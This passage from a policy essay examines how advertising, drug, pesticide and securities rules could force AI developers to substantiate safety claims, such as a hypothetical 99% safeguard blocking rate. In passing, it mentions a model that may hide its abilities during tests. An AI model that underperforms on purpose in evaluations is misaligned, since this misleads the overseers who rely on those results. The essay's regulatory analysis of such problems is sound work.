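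The strongest reply to *King Bio* is that officials lack the resources to pursue most doubtful claims, as the FTC said of itself in 1971. When the California Court of Appeal called the restriction rational, it did not consider how often prosecutors used section 17508. An outside group could take its evidence to any of California's 58 district attorneys and ask that office to demand substantiation. But few county prosecutors have staff who could judge a study of laboratory skills.

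### Rivals in court and "tests prove" claims

A rival company could have used the argument that failed for Kwan. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets companies sue over false advertising that is likely to damage them. The plaintiff normally has to prove the claim false, and showing that the advertiser's evidence is weak is not enough. But when an advertisement makes an "establishment" claim, meaning it says that tests prove something, the advertiser must identify the tests, and the plaintiff can win by proving that they do not show what the advertisement says. The court refused Kwan's request to apply this rule to consumer suits.

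Suppose the invented developer's advertisements attribute its 99% figure to expert testing. A rival could make the developer identify the tests, and might find that the testers sent only undisguised requests. The rival could then argue, without measuring the true rate itself, that the tests do not support a claim about all hazardous requests. The developer could avoid this rule by not mentioning the testing, because the rival would then have to prove the 99% figure false. Developers describe test results throughout their system cards, so much of what they say there is at least worded like an establishment claim. A court would still have to decide whether a system card is "commercial advertising or promotion", as the Act requires.

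### The National Advertising Division

The American advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971, when it faced calls for government regulation. The nonprofit BBB National Programs runs it. Any company or non-governmental organisation can file a challenge, and NAD also opens cases itself. According to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the burden of proof is on the advertiser. The challenger has to list the claims, explain why they are misleading and attach whatever evidence it has.

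In a standard case each side usually sends two letters, and the advertiser has the last word. NAD then meets the challenger and the advertiser separately, generally for 60 to 90 minutes each. After it sends the advertiser a draft decision, the advertiser has five business days to state whether it will comply or appeal to a review board. The whole process usually takes four to six months. BBB National Programs lists these terms for 2026, with fees that rise with the challenger's revenue:

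| Track | Suitable cases | Opening letter | Fee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Track SWIFT | One clear issue, no complex evidence | Up to 5 pages | $12,600 to $55,650 | Within 20 business days of the start |
| Standard | Several claims about one product or line | Up to 20 pages | $8,400 to $50,400 | About 20 business days after the final meeting |
| Complex | Technical evidence, or claims about many products | Up to 30 pages | $25,200 to $82,950 | About 30 business days after the final meeting |

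NAD's procedures address the trade-secret problem that worried the court in *King Bio*. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), an advertiser can show confidential material to NAD alone, but must give the challenger a full summary of it, including the methods and results as far as possible. An AI developer could use this rule to withhold hazardous biological details from a rival. NAD can consult outside experts, but it may decline a case that is too technical for it to analyse meaningfully. A dispute about whether a model hides its abilities during tests could easily be too technical. NAD also closes a case if the claim is already the subject of a lawsuit.

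Participation is voluntary. If an advertiser ignores NAD or rejects its recommendations, NAD refers the case to a government agency, usually the FTC, and announces the referral in a press release. It may also report the advertisement to the platform that carried it. BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives these referrals priority, but the FTC does not have to act on them. NAD also cannot award money, as its deputy director, Katherine Armstrong, explains in *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*.

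BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of compliance. NAD closed 119 new cases that year, referred eight of them (about 7%) to the government, and closed another 19 without a decision. Of the remaining 92, 86 ended with the advertiser expected to change or drop at least one claim. Most advertisers therefore promised to comply, though some broke the promise. NAD also finished 24 follow-up reviews, four of which ended in a referral. Laifen, a maker of hair dryers, agreed in January 2024 to stop calling them the "fastest". Its rival Dyson later complained that Laifen had not complied, and BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Laifen to Federal and State Regulatory Authorities* (2026) announced the referral two years after the original case.

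### NAD's decisions on AI products

The National Advertising Division (NAD) opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024. In 2025 it examined Apple's advertising for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone 16 and other devices. Apple's website listed the features under the words "Available Now", although several arrived only in December 2024 or March 2025. Apple pointed to a footnote, press releases and support pages that explained the timing. In *Apple Intelligence* (2025), NAD found that the footnote was too easy to miss and that Apple had no support for the claims when it first made them. Releasing the features before the decision did not cure the original claims. By the same reasoning, a developer could not describe a safeguard as working before switching it on. Apple disagreed with the findings but said it would follow the recommendations.

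The main dispute in the National Advertising Division (NAD) case *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) was over a survey of 885 users. Microsoft advertised that up to 75% of users "say they are more productive" with its AI assistant, and the survey answers matched that figure. NAD objected that the survey measured how productive people felt, and that people who know Copilot is a productivity tool may be biased in its favour. It found that the word "say" did not solve the problem, because the exact percentages and time periods made the claim sound objective. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it asked novices whether a model had helped them instead of measuring what they could do.

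NAD was more lenient about Copilot's undisclosed file-size limits. Microsoft's internal data showed that very few users ever reached them, so NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. That reasoning suits office software, but it would be dangerous for a biology safeguard, where the concern is the rare user who gets past it.

The closest case to a claimed 99% blocking rate involves a system that monitors care home residents for falls. In BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026), NAD accepted the claim of "over 99% accuracy" but told SafelyYou to disclose that it came from a single study. NAD rejected the broad claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". It could similarly accept the hypothetical developer's safeguard figure if the developer disclosed how few tests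 were behind it.

An advertiser can also avoid a ruling by dropping the claim. Microsoft permanently dropped five productivity claims during its case, including one that users finished everyday tasks 29% faster, and NAD did not examine the evidence for them. Kami Vision did the same with its claims about a fall-detecting camera, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims*. The public then never learns whether the company had evidence. This would matter more for an AI developer's claim about weapons, because the model would stay on the market with its abilities unchanged.

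Whether NAD would accept a challenge to a system card is uncertain. It reviews paid commercial messages that try to persuade an audience of the value of a product or company. In the Microsoft case it counted online support pages as advertising because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences. A challenger could make the same argument about a system card on a site that sells subscriptions.

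NAD opened all of these AI cases itself, although competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases it closed in 2025, including follow-ups. Competitors usually file to protect their sales, and they can expect retaliation. Two makers of tooth-whitening products, GuruNanda and Oral Essentials, each won changes to the other's advertising that year. A frontier developer that questioned a rival's claim about novices and weapons could face the same question about its own model, and its evidence might be no better. A nonprofit would not face that risk, and could file a standard challenge for $10,500 if its revenue was under $250 million, or for less if it could show hardship. It would have to avoid publicising the challenge while the case was under way, because NAD can refuse to continue if a party does so.

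## Drugs and pesticides, where the maker must prove its case

The maker of a new drug or pesticide cannot legally sell it in the United States until a federal agency accepts the evidence, whereas advertisers can make claims first and answer for them later. The agency can also demand better evidence for older products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rechecked what companies claimed for thousands of older drugs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to recheck about 50,000 pesticide products. In both cases the law put the burden of proof on the makers, but the products generally stayed on sale while officials reviewed them, sometimes for decades.

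### Approval before sale

Under a 1938 law, the maker of a new drug had to file an application with evidence of safety, and the application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that the maker must also show that the drug works, and cannot sell it until the FDA approves it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973).

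The maker needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label says. In practice, the maker has to prove each use it wants on the label. People who propose FDA-style approval for AI usually have this stage in mind. A challenge to a model already in use is more like what the FDA did about drugs it had already let onto the market.

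### The review of older drugs

Between 1938 and 1962, 9,457 drug applications took effect on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale when the law changed. Companies were also selling thousands of copies of approved drugs without having applied. Congress gave the makers two years to collect evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could withdraw approval from any drug that lacked it.

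The FDA asked outside experts to make the first assessment, which began in April 1966 (National Academies, *The Drug Efficacy Study*, 2013). The makers sent in their best evidence, and panels of specialists rated about 16,500 claims. The panels judged that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs had enough for every use their makers claimed. A drug could work and still get a bad rating if its maker had never run a proper trial.

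The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, which puts the number of drugs reviewed at a little over 3,400, describes the steps that followed. The agency studied each panel's report and published its own finding. If it thought the evidence was lacking, it gave notice and offered the maker a chance to request a hearing. If the maker did not request one, or the FDA refused, the agency withdrew its approval, and the maker and anyone selling an identical or similar drug had to stop selling it.

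Hynson, the company in the Supreme Court case, sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA had warned the company early on that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but let the drug onto the market in 1953 because the law then covered only safety. When the panel reviewed Lutrexin, Hynson sent a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not persuaded, and after looking at further material, the FDA announced it would withdraw its approval.

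By 1970 the FDA had rules defining an adequate study. A study needed a clear objective, a method of choosing and assigning patients that limited bias, a control group and a proper analysis of the data. The control patients could receive no treatment, a placebo or another effective drug, and in some cases past experience of the disease could serve as the control. The FDA would not consider isolated case reports. It would also refuse a hearing to any company that could not offer any evidence in the required form, and it refused one to Hynson.

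The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this rule. The FDA may refuse a hearing when it is clear from the start that the maker has offered no evidence that appears to meet the standards. The Court had "no doubt" that the FDA could never finish the review if it had to hold a hearing for every drug the panels had questioned, since many of the hearings would be futile. It also agreed that doctors' sincere belief in a drug cannot replace controlled trials. Hynson still got its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its material was good enough to deserve one.

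A footnote to the decision limits when the FDA can refuse a hearing. It can do so when a study breaks a precise requirement, such as the one to include a summary of the methods of analysis. But the rules also required patients to be "suitable" for the study, and it might be wrong to refuse a hearing on that ground, because a reader can't always tell from the paper whether they were. Under similar rules, the invented AI developer would probably get a hearing for its study of a dozen novices, because half of them worked without the model and so formed a control group. A developer that sent only a letter from a biologist who thought the model harmless would not get a hearing. To screen out the small study as well, a regulator would have to write a minimum number of participants into the rules.

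The Court also let the FDA rule on a drug and all its copies in one order, as long as every maker had a chance to be heard. Otherwise one company would have to stop selling while its competitors kept selling the same product until the agency reached them. An AI regulator could use this idea mainly for products that a single company builds on the same model, because two developers' models are not copies of each other in this sense.

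The FDA has closed most of these cases. It issued its latest final decision, on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen, on 27 May 2026, just over sixty years after the outside study began. Five proceedings remain open, all with docket numbers from the 1970s, and the drugs may stay on sale in the meantime. One concerns amphetamines as a treatment for obesity, where a request for a hearing was still unanswered when the FDA Law Blog published *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. The threshold for a hearing spared the FDA many pointless hearings, but a company that met it could keep selling its drug for a very long time.

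The outside panels were probably the most successful part of the review, since they rated thousands of claims within about three years. *DESI for Devices* proposes a similar role for third parties in judging medical devices, so the work does not fall only to manufacturers and the FDA. An AI regulator could also use panels, though it would have to find enough experts who don't depend on the developers for work or access to their models.

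### Makena's failed trial

The FDA sometimes approves a drug early, on evidence that it improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the maker must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, this way in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, a little over a third of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA still wanted proof that the babies were healthier.

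The confirmatory trial had 1,708 participants, and its results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost as common with the drug (11.0%) as with the placebo (11.5%), and roughly one baby in twenty in each group died or had a serious complication. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The maker argued that most of the women in the trial lived outside the United States and were at lower risk, so the drug might still help the patients American doctors prescribed it to. The FDA held a hearing in October 2022, where its advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency withdrew approval on 6 April 2023.

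Makena stayed on the market for about four years after the trial failed, even though the maker had agreed to the test in advance and the result was not close. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer publish a provisional claim about novices on condition that it finish a named study by a fixed date. The regulator would have to settle beforehand who the participants should be, or a developer with a bad result could argue, as Makena's maker did, that the study had tested the wrong people.

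### Supplement claims and evidence on file

The rules for dietary supplements are much lighter. Under a 1994 law, a company can say, for example, that its product supports the immune system without asking the FDA first. It must have evidence that the claim is true and not misleading, notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the product with the claim, and print a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated the claim. The company certifies in the notice that it has the evidence, but does not have to submit that evidence. It cannot claim that the product treats or prevents a disease, because the FDA would then regulate the product as a drug.

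Nobody outside the company needs to look at the file until an official asks for it. In advertising, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. Stephanie Guyon, an Idaho deputy attorney general writing for the National Association of Attorneys General in 2020, notes that the disclaimer does not excuse a deceptive advertisement. She also describes how the FTC ordered the juice maker POM Wonderful to have two randomised trials before making further disease claims. A federal appeals court ruled that this went too far, but left open whether the FTC could justify such a requirement in another case. POM had argued that the order violated its right to free speech, and an American AI regulator that demanded a fixed number of studies for every safety claim could expect the same argument.

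AI developers already publish claims and keep most of the evidence to themselves. Applying the supplement rules to them would add a dated notice and a signed statement that the evidence exists. This would be a very small burden for developers, and it would help a later challenger because the company could not easily dispute when it made the claim or whether it said it had evidence.

### The presumption against pesticides

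Under American pesticide law, the EPA can register a pesticide only if it works without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The law defines these by weighing the risks of using the pesticide against its economic, social and environmental benefits. In 1972 Congress told the EPA to apply this standard to every pesticide already on sale by 1976. *Regulating Pesticides* (Hornstein, 1993), a report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, describes how the plan failed.

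The EPA's lawyers began by winning long hearings against a few notorious pesticides, including DDT. To make their job easier, they concentrated on whether a chemical caused cancer in animals, whether many people came into contact with it, and whether pests were becoming resistant to it. But the agency had 50,000 products to review, so a few victories made little difference. Its scientists therefore turned the lawyers' shortcut into a general screening procedure called the "rebuttable presumption against registration".

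The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described the procedure in *Need For a Formal Risk/Benefit Review of the Pesticide Chlordane* (1980). The EPA published a notice if a pesticide met any of its risk criteria, such as causing cancer or mutations in laboratory animals, or having no antidote for people who had been exposed. To rebut the notice, the maker had to prove that people's actual exposure did not cause the harm, or that the study behind the notice was invalid. If it succeeded, the EPA dropped the matter. Otherwise, the EPA weighed the pesticide's risks against its benefits and could cancel the registration, restrict the pesticide's use or require changes to the product. A maker that disagreed could demand a formal hearing and then go to court.

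The presumption determined when a maker had to answer, while a separate rule gave the maker the burden of persuasion, so it lost if the evidence was even. The EPA's staff only had to present a case first at the hearing. The D.C. Circuit (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this arrangement in a dispute over the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, reasoning that the Administrative Procedure Act gives the side seeking an order only the burden of production. The Supreme Court rejected that reading of the Act in *Greenwich Collieries* in 1994, so an American agency now needs support in a more specific statute to place the burden of persuasion on a company it is acting against. A legislature that wanted AI developers to bear this burden would do best to say so explicitly in the law.

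Chlordane also shows that an agency can fail to act on an automatic trigger. After studies found that chlordane caused cancer in mice, the EPA moved in 1974 to cancel most of its uses, but not the main one, killing termites under houses. In the mid-1970s the Air Force tested the air in 753 military homes and found more than a trace of chlordane in 62% of the samples, but none in the 22 untreated homes. The EPA's rules required it to open the presumption procedure for any pesticide that caused cancer in animals, yet in August 1980 the GAO was still urging the EPA to do so.

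### Special review and its delays

A public notice that the government presumed a product to be dangerous could damage sales before the maker had answered. In 1978, after complaints about the "indictment-like characteristics" of the process, Congress required the EPA to have a validated test or other significant evidence before starting it. The procedure was also renamed "special review", a milder term. In 1985 the EPA rewrote the risk criteria to give itself more flexibility. By then it was sending the maker a private warning first and dropping the case if the maker could explain the problem away. The maker still bore the burden of persuasion.

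The older procedure had some effect. Hornstein reports about 35 presumption notices in the late 1970s, and GAO's *Delays and Unresolved Issues Plague New Pesticide Protection Programs* credits the programme with ending some or all uses of about 20 pesticides. According to the EPA's *Special Review Process*, the agency has reviewed more than 100 pesticides under one name or the other since the 1970s.

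Both versions were slow. The GAO (1986) found that 32 completed reviews had generally taken two to six years, though the EPA had meant them to be quick. According to Hornstein, the review of the fungicide captan took nine years, fungicides containing cadmium took ten, and a related group of fungicides took more than twelve. If the EPA decided to cancel a registration after a review, the maker could demand a formal hearing, and such hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. In 1989 the EPA's head, William Reilly, complained that the United States could halt trading in a bad stock sooner than it could remove a bad pesticide.

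Politics and money account for part of the delay. Gasior (1989), in *Pesticide Safety Regulation under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act*, reports that by 1984 the EPA had identified 68 pesticides as candidates for review but had opened only 36 cases, none between April 1981 and March 1984. Over roughly the same period, the review staff fell from at least 85 people to 22. The EPA had also decided to wait for complete data on a pesticide before acting on a warning sign. An EPA official told a congressional hearing that knowing more at the start would speed up the rest of the process, and a committee staff member asked him how many warning signs the agency needed.

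The makers bore the burden of proof but had little reason to hurry, because they could sell the pesticide until the EPA finished. Each extra stage that gave them a fair chance to reply also gave them more time on the market. Hornstein blames the formal hearing above all. He argues that the EPA compromised beforehand because both sides knew how much staff time a hearing would take. He wanted Congress to replace the hearing with written comments and a limited right to question the evidence. The FDA had a similar problem with older drugs, but the *Hynson* rule let it deny a hearing to companies that had no proper studies.

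By 1993 the EPA had gone five years without opening a special review. It negotiated label changes instead, which was faster but less open. For example, in 1988 it told the makers of the weedkiller atrazine that it was considering a review. One of them disputed the EPA's view of the risk but offered to limit use to certified workers and require them to wear protective clothing. The EPA later decided against the review, partly because the main manufacturer had persuaded it to reinterpret a study of dogs. The threat of a formal challenge can produce both evidence and precautions, but outsiders had no way to judge whether the EPA had settled for too little.

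### Ordering the missing studies

In 1978 Congress also gave the EPA a simpler tool, the data call-in, which orders the makers of a pesticide to supply specified studies by a deadline. Each maker has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to get the data, and makers of the same pesticide can share the cost. If a maker does not comply, the EPA can suspend its registration, which stops sales, without having to prove that the pesticide is dangerous. The maker can ask for a hearing, but mainly on whether it did what the order required.

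This matters most when the existing evidence is worthless. In 1976 a government scientist discovered that Industrial BioTest, a laboratory that tested chemicals for many manufacturers, had been submitting falsified research. Its work supported the registrations of more than 200 pesticides, and the EPA eventually judged 90% of its studies invalid. Yet Gasior recounts that the EPA believed it could not cancel a registration just because the data were false. It needed evidence of harm, which invalid studies could not provide. With a call-in, the EPA can act because a study is missing. In 1993, after former employees of another laboratory admitted wrongdoing, the EPA ordered 13 companies to replace more than 290 of the laboratory's studies.

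Call-ins still left room for delay. In 1983 the EPA concluded that the 129 studies of atrazine it had reviewed were not enough to judge the pesticide's long-term effects. It asked for work to fill 48 gaps, with the last study due in November 1987, and a year after that deadline it ordered 35 more studies. Companies risked little by missing a deadline, because the EPA had to restore a suspended registration without further penalty as soon as the data arrived. Hornstein proposed fines for late or inadequate data, and automatic suspension of the most important pesticides if significant gaps remained on a date set by Congress. But he admitted that suspending a pesticide for lack of data could do harm, since farmers might switch to something worse.

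The full recheck that Congress had ordered for 1976 was still far from complete two decades later. By August 1995 the EPA had made decisions on about 2,100 of 18,200 products, according to the GAO, and expected to finish in 2005 at the earliest. The EPA's *Pesticides Procedural Regulations for Registration Review* (2006) then set up a continuing programme to check whether existing pesticides still meet the standard.

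### What carries over to AI, and what does not

An AI regulator could copy the risk criteria fairly directly. OpenAI already uses a warning threshold on its test of hands-on biological knowledge. A law could provide that any model above such a threshold is presumed to help novices until the developer shows otherwise. The law would have to specify how to count refusals, because that determines whether GPT-6 Astra falls above or below the threshold. European legislators have recently used presumptions in product liability to help injured people in court. The chlordane case suggests letting someone other than the regulator start the process when a model crosses the threshold.

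The years of delay suggest that a developer that has not produced adequate evidence by the deadline should have to withdraw its claim at once and keep it withdrawn while the dispute continues. The EPA hesitated to suspend pesticides partly because farmers relied on them, but no one relies on a safety claim in a system card in that way. Withdrawing the claim protects people, however, only if customers or officials change what they do as a result.

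Data call-ins would suit claims about safeguards. A regulator could order the developer of the invented model to test its 99% blocking rate on a named version, with a stated number of requests from people trying to evade the filters, and report every result. Ordering a good study of novices would be harder, because there is no standard method and the regulator would have to specify the task, the participants' training and the amount of help that counts as "meaningful". The EPA faced scientific disputes over pesticides too. By 1993 it was looking at 15 kinds of harm, and one of its officials remarked that "no two scientists in the free world" agreed on how to deal with some of the newer ones. But it could usually name a recognised type of study that a laboratory would know how to carry out.

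The drug rules also depend on the maker wanting to show an effect. A drug company with a weak trial will probably find no effect and lose its case, so it has a reason to run a better one. A developer that wants to show its model gives no meaningful help has a reason to run a weak one. Suppose one novice in six could complete a laboratory task without the model, and the model raised this to one in two. A trial with six people in each group would have only about a 4% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, whereas one with 150 in each group would almost certainly find it. Rules for absence claims would therefore have to require a control group and state how large an effect the study must be able to detect.

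The FDA's rules require the drug in a trial to be standardised in identity, strength, quality and purity, so that the results apply to what patients will take. The pesticide captan was the same chemical when the EPA finished its review in 1989 as when it started in 1980, so the findings were still useful. The long-term animal tests the EPA orders can take four years, and an AI developer may change its model or safeguards several times in that period. Even if the developer preserved the tested version, a regulator would need a rule for deciding when a new version is similar enough for the old evidence to count.

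## Investment claims and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can halt trading in a suspect stock, has several ways to make firms back up what they tell investors. An investment adviser must be able to substantiate the facts in its advertisements whenever the SEC asks. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must answer letters from SEC staff questioning individual sentences in its prospectus. If the final documents contain a false statement, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company's directors and the banks that handled the sale must prove that they checked it. These requirements put the burden of proof on different parties, and an AI developer would normally face only the last two.

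### The marketing rule for investment advisers

The SEC's marketing rule, Rule 206(4)-1, covers firms that manage other people's money or advise them on investments. Advisers have had to comply since November 2022. According to the SEC's summary, an adviser may not include a material statement of fact in an advertisement unless it has a "reasonable basis" for expecting to be able to support the statement if the agency demands proof. A fact is material if a reasonable client would consider it important.

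The SEC first proposed to ban every unsubstantiated material claim. After advisers objected that this would cover opinions, it limited the final rule to statements of fact, such as a claim that all of a firm's managers hold a certain qualification. An adviser can prove its belief was reasonable with a record made when the advertisement ran, or with internal procedures for checking claims. Evans and Thornton, lawyers at a trade association for investment funds, point out that under the release, if an adviser can't substantiate a claim on demand, the SEC presumes that it had no reasonable basis.

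The rule mainly helps the SEC's examiners, who can inspect advisers' records without first suspecting wrongdoing. In InvestmentNews' *Marketing rule ‘represents balance’ in mandate to back up claims*, an SEC official named Bartmann calls the requirement "kind of critical" for examinations, but adds that firms need not keep a file on every claim they have made. Mark Perlow, a lawyer at Dechert, points out in the same article that advisers always needed a reasonable basis for statements of fact. Examiners can now demand all the backup at once and presume a violation if the firm can't produce it. In September 2024 the SEC settled with nine advisers over breaches of the rule, some involving unsubstantiated claims, for a combined $1.24 million. In 2026 the SEC created a new post for AI and examinations, which Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, reads as a possible sign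 of more enforcement.

This standard is slightly less strict than the reasonable-basis standard in advertising, because the adviser needs good grounds to expect that it can produce the evidence but may not need to have all of it on file. If a legislature applied the same wording to the hypothetical AI developer, the developer could still defend its 99% figure after losing the results of a proper safeguard test, because it could expect a new test to give a similar result. It could not defend the claim about novices that way, because no developer can expect to produce a sound laboratory study on demand unless it has already done one.

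### Comment letters on company filings

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. SEC staff review the draft and send numbered comments. Under federal law, the registration would take effect automatically after 20 days, but companies normally include a clause that postpones this until the SEC agrees. The staff don't recommend agreement while important comments are unresolved, so a company that wants to sell its shares quickly has a strong reason to answer them.

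CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, submitted a confidential draft of its registration on 16 December 2024. Four weeks later, the SEC (2025) sent its first comments. CoreWeave could provide the requested information and amend the draft, or explain why a comment did not apply. It submitted an amended draft on 22 January. The SEC sent more comments on 5 February, CoreWeave amended the draft on 11 February, and the SEC sent a third letter on 24 February. CoreWeave filed its registration publicly a week later, and its shares began trading on 28 March.

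The SEC's comments can come close to demanding substantiation. Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues, in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, collected 92 comments on AI that the SEC sent to 56 companies between 2021 and October 2024. About 30% concerned unsupported or unqualified statements. One company had written that its "unique and cutting-edge solution" left it well placed to profit from conversational AI. SEC staff told it to make clear whose belief this was and explain the basis, or revise the sentence. They asked another company for the source of its claim to be a leader in its field, and told a third to distinguish what its technology could already do from what it hoped to build.

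Some of these questions would suit safety claims. The staff asked one company how it had developed and validated its algorithms, and how often it repeated the validation. Another company had to reconcile a statement that its software did not rely on large historical data sets with a sentence saying that it used historical data. An official could ask the invented developer how it measured the 99% figure, and why it warned of misuse by novices in its prospectus but ruled out meaningful help in its system card.

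However, the staff check whether investors get a fair description and don't test whether it is true. Every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy or adequacy, and a company that suggests otherwise commits a crime. A company can also satisfy many staff comments by deleting a claim or putting "we believe" in front of it.

Outsiders can't read the letters until the sale is over. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect before publishing them, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026). Their *Post-mortem* follows the review of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX submitted its draft on 30 March 2026 and received 56 comments on 24 April, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. After four rounds of comments, it went public on 12 June, and the letters appeared on 13 July.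 The wait for the design firm Figma's letters had been almost two months.

Usvyatsky and McKenna had tried to guess the staff's questions in May by comparing SpaceX's confidential draft with its public filing. They guessed several correctly, including those on monthly active users. The staff had repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not present that figure. But this method can't detect questions that the company answered without changing its text. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group wanted to know whether the staff had asked about testing for a fall in the value of certain assets. The group had to wait for the letters to find out. Even the letters may not include the evidence, because companies can give supporting documents to the staff separately and ask for them back. That would help an AI developer with hazardous test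 data, but outside experts couldn't check the staff's judgment.

### Section 11 and ordinary fraud

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers have to prove the misstatement or omission and show that it was material. But they don't have to prove that anyone lied, because the company is liable even for an honest mistake, and they usually don't have to show that they read the registration statement.

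The directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) have a defence if they can prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge rejected the underwriters' defence because they had relied on management's answers without checking them against the company's records.

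Underwriters therefore have a reason to run something like a challenge procedure before the sale. Their lawyers commonly ask for a document to support each factual statement in a draft prospectus. If the invented developer wanted to include its claim about novices, the underwriting bank could refuse to proceed until it had seen the study of twelve people. An outsider with an ordinary account has no such power. But the bank earns its fee only if the sale goes ahead, and its lawyers may not know whether twelve people are enough to support the claim.

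The developer could use an outside evaluator to make up for that lack of expertise. If the evaluator agreed to be named as the expert responsible for a passage on safety tests, it would become liable for that passage. The directors and underwriters would then have an easier defence, since they would only have to show that they had no reasonable grounds to disbelieve the passage. A statute on AI claims could make evaluators liable for their findings in the same way, but this might also make them very reluctant to be named.

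In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI developer that says "We believe our model gives novices no meaningful help" could mislead investors in the same way if it had never tested the model with novices.

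An investor who sues for ordinary securities fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 has a much harder job, because she must prove that the company intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Since 1995, her complaint has also had to include facts that strongly suggest this state of mind and make it at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. She normally can't obtain the company's files until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, which is much the same Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. The same restriction generally applies to section 11 suits in federal court, but those investors don't have to prove intent.

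The rule that applies depends partly on where the developer makes its claim. Section 11, the stricter rule, covers claims in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, but normally not a system card on a website. A developer may therefore face Section 11 only for the few safety claims it chooses to put in its prospectus. Rule 10b-5 can cover a system card if investors could be expected to rely on it.

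### SEC cases over exaggerated AI claims

The best-known cases involve companies that said their products used more AI than they did.

| Firm | Claim | What the SEC alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' own data to help choose investments | It had not used the data this way | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false, and it had no documents to support it | $175,000 penalty |
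| Presto Automation, a public company (2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and earlier units ran on another firm's technology | No civil penalty |
| Nate, a start-up (2025) | Its AI completed online purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Lawsuit against its founder, Albert Saniger |

Both adviser cases involved the marketing rule. When SEC examiners questioned Delphia in 2021, the firm admitted that it had not used client data as it claimed. The demand for evidence therefore exposed the problem early, but Delphia kept making similar claims until 2023, and the eventual penalty was small.

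The law firm Gunderson Dettmer explains that Presto paid nothing because it was in poor financial condition, had cooperated and had improved its disclosures. The Presto case was probably the SEC's first such case against a public company. Nate was private, but the SEC's fraud rules cover private fundraising too. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, compares the Saniger case with that of Theranos, which raised more than $700 million by claiming that its device could run many tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC by paying a $500,000 penalty, giving up 18.9 million shares and her voting control, and accepting a ten-year ban on running public companies.

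In the Presto and Nate cases, investigators could get strong evidence from the workers who were doing the work attributed to the AI. There are no equivalent witnesses for the claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help. Claims about a developer's own practices are more like the claims in those two cases, since staff would know whether the company had paused work on a model.

The SEC has also shown some interest in AI developers. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Meanwhile, the SEC's total number of enforcement actions has continued to fall, to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say they don't measure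 success by the number of cases.

### Frontier developers in the public markets

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and filed the statement publicly on 26 October. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its stated public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

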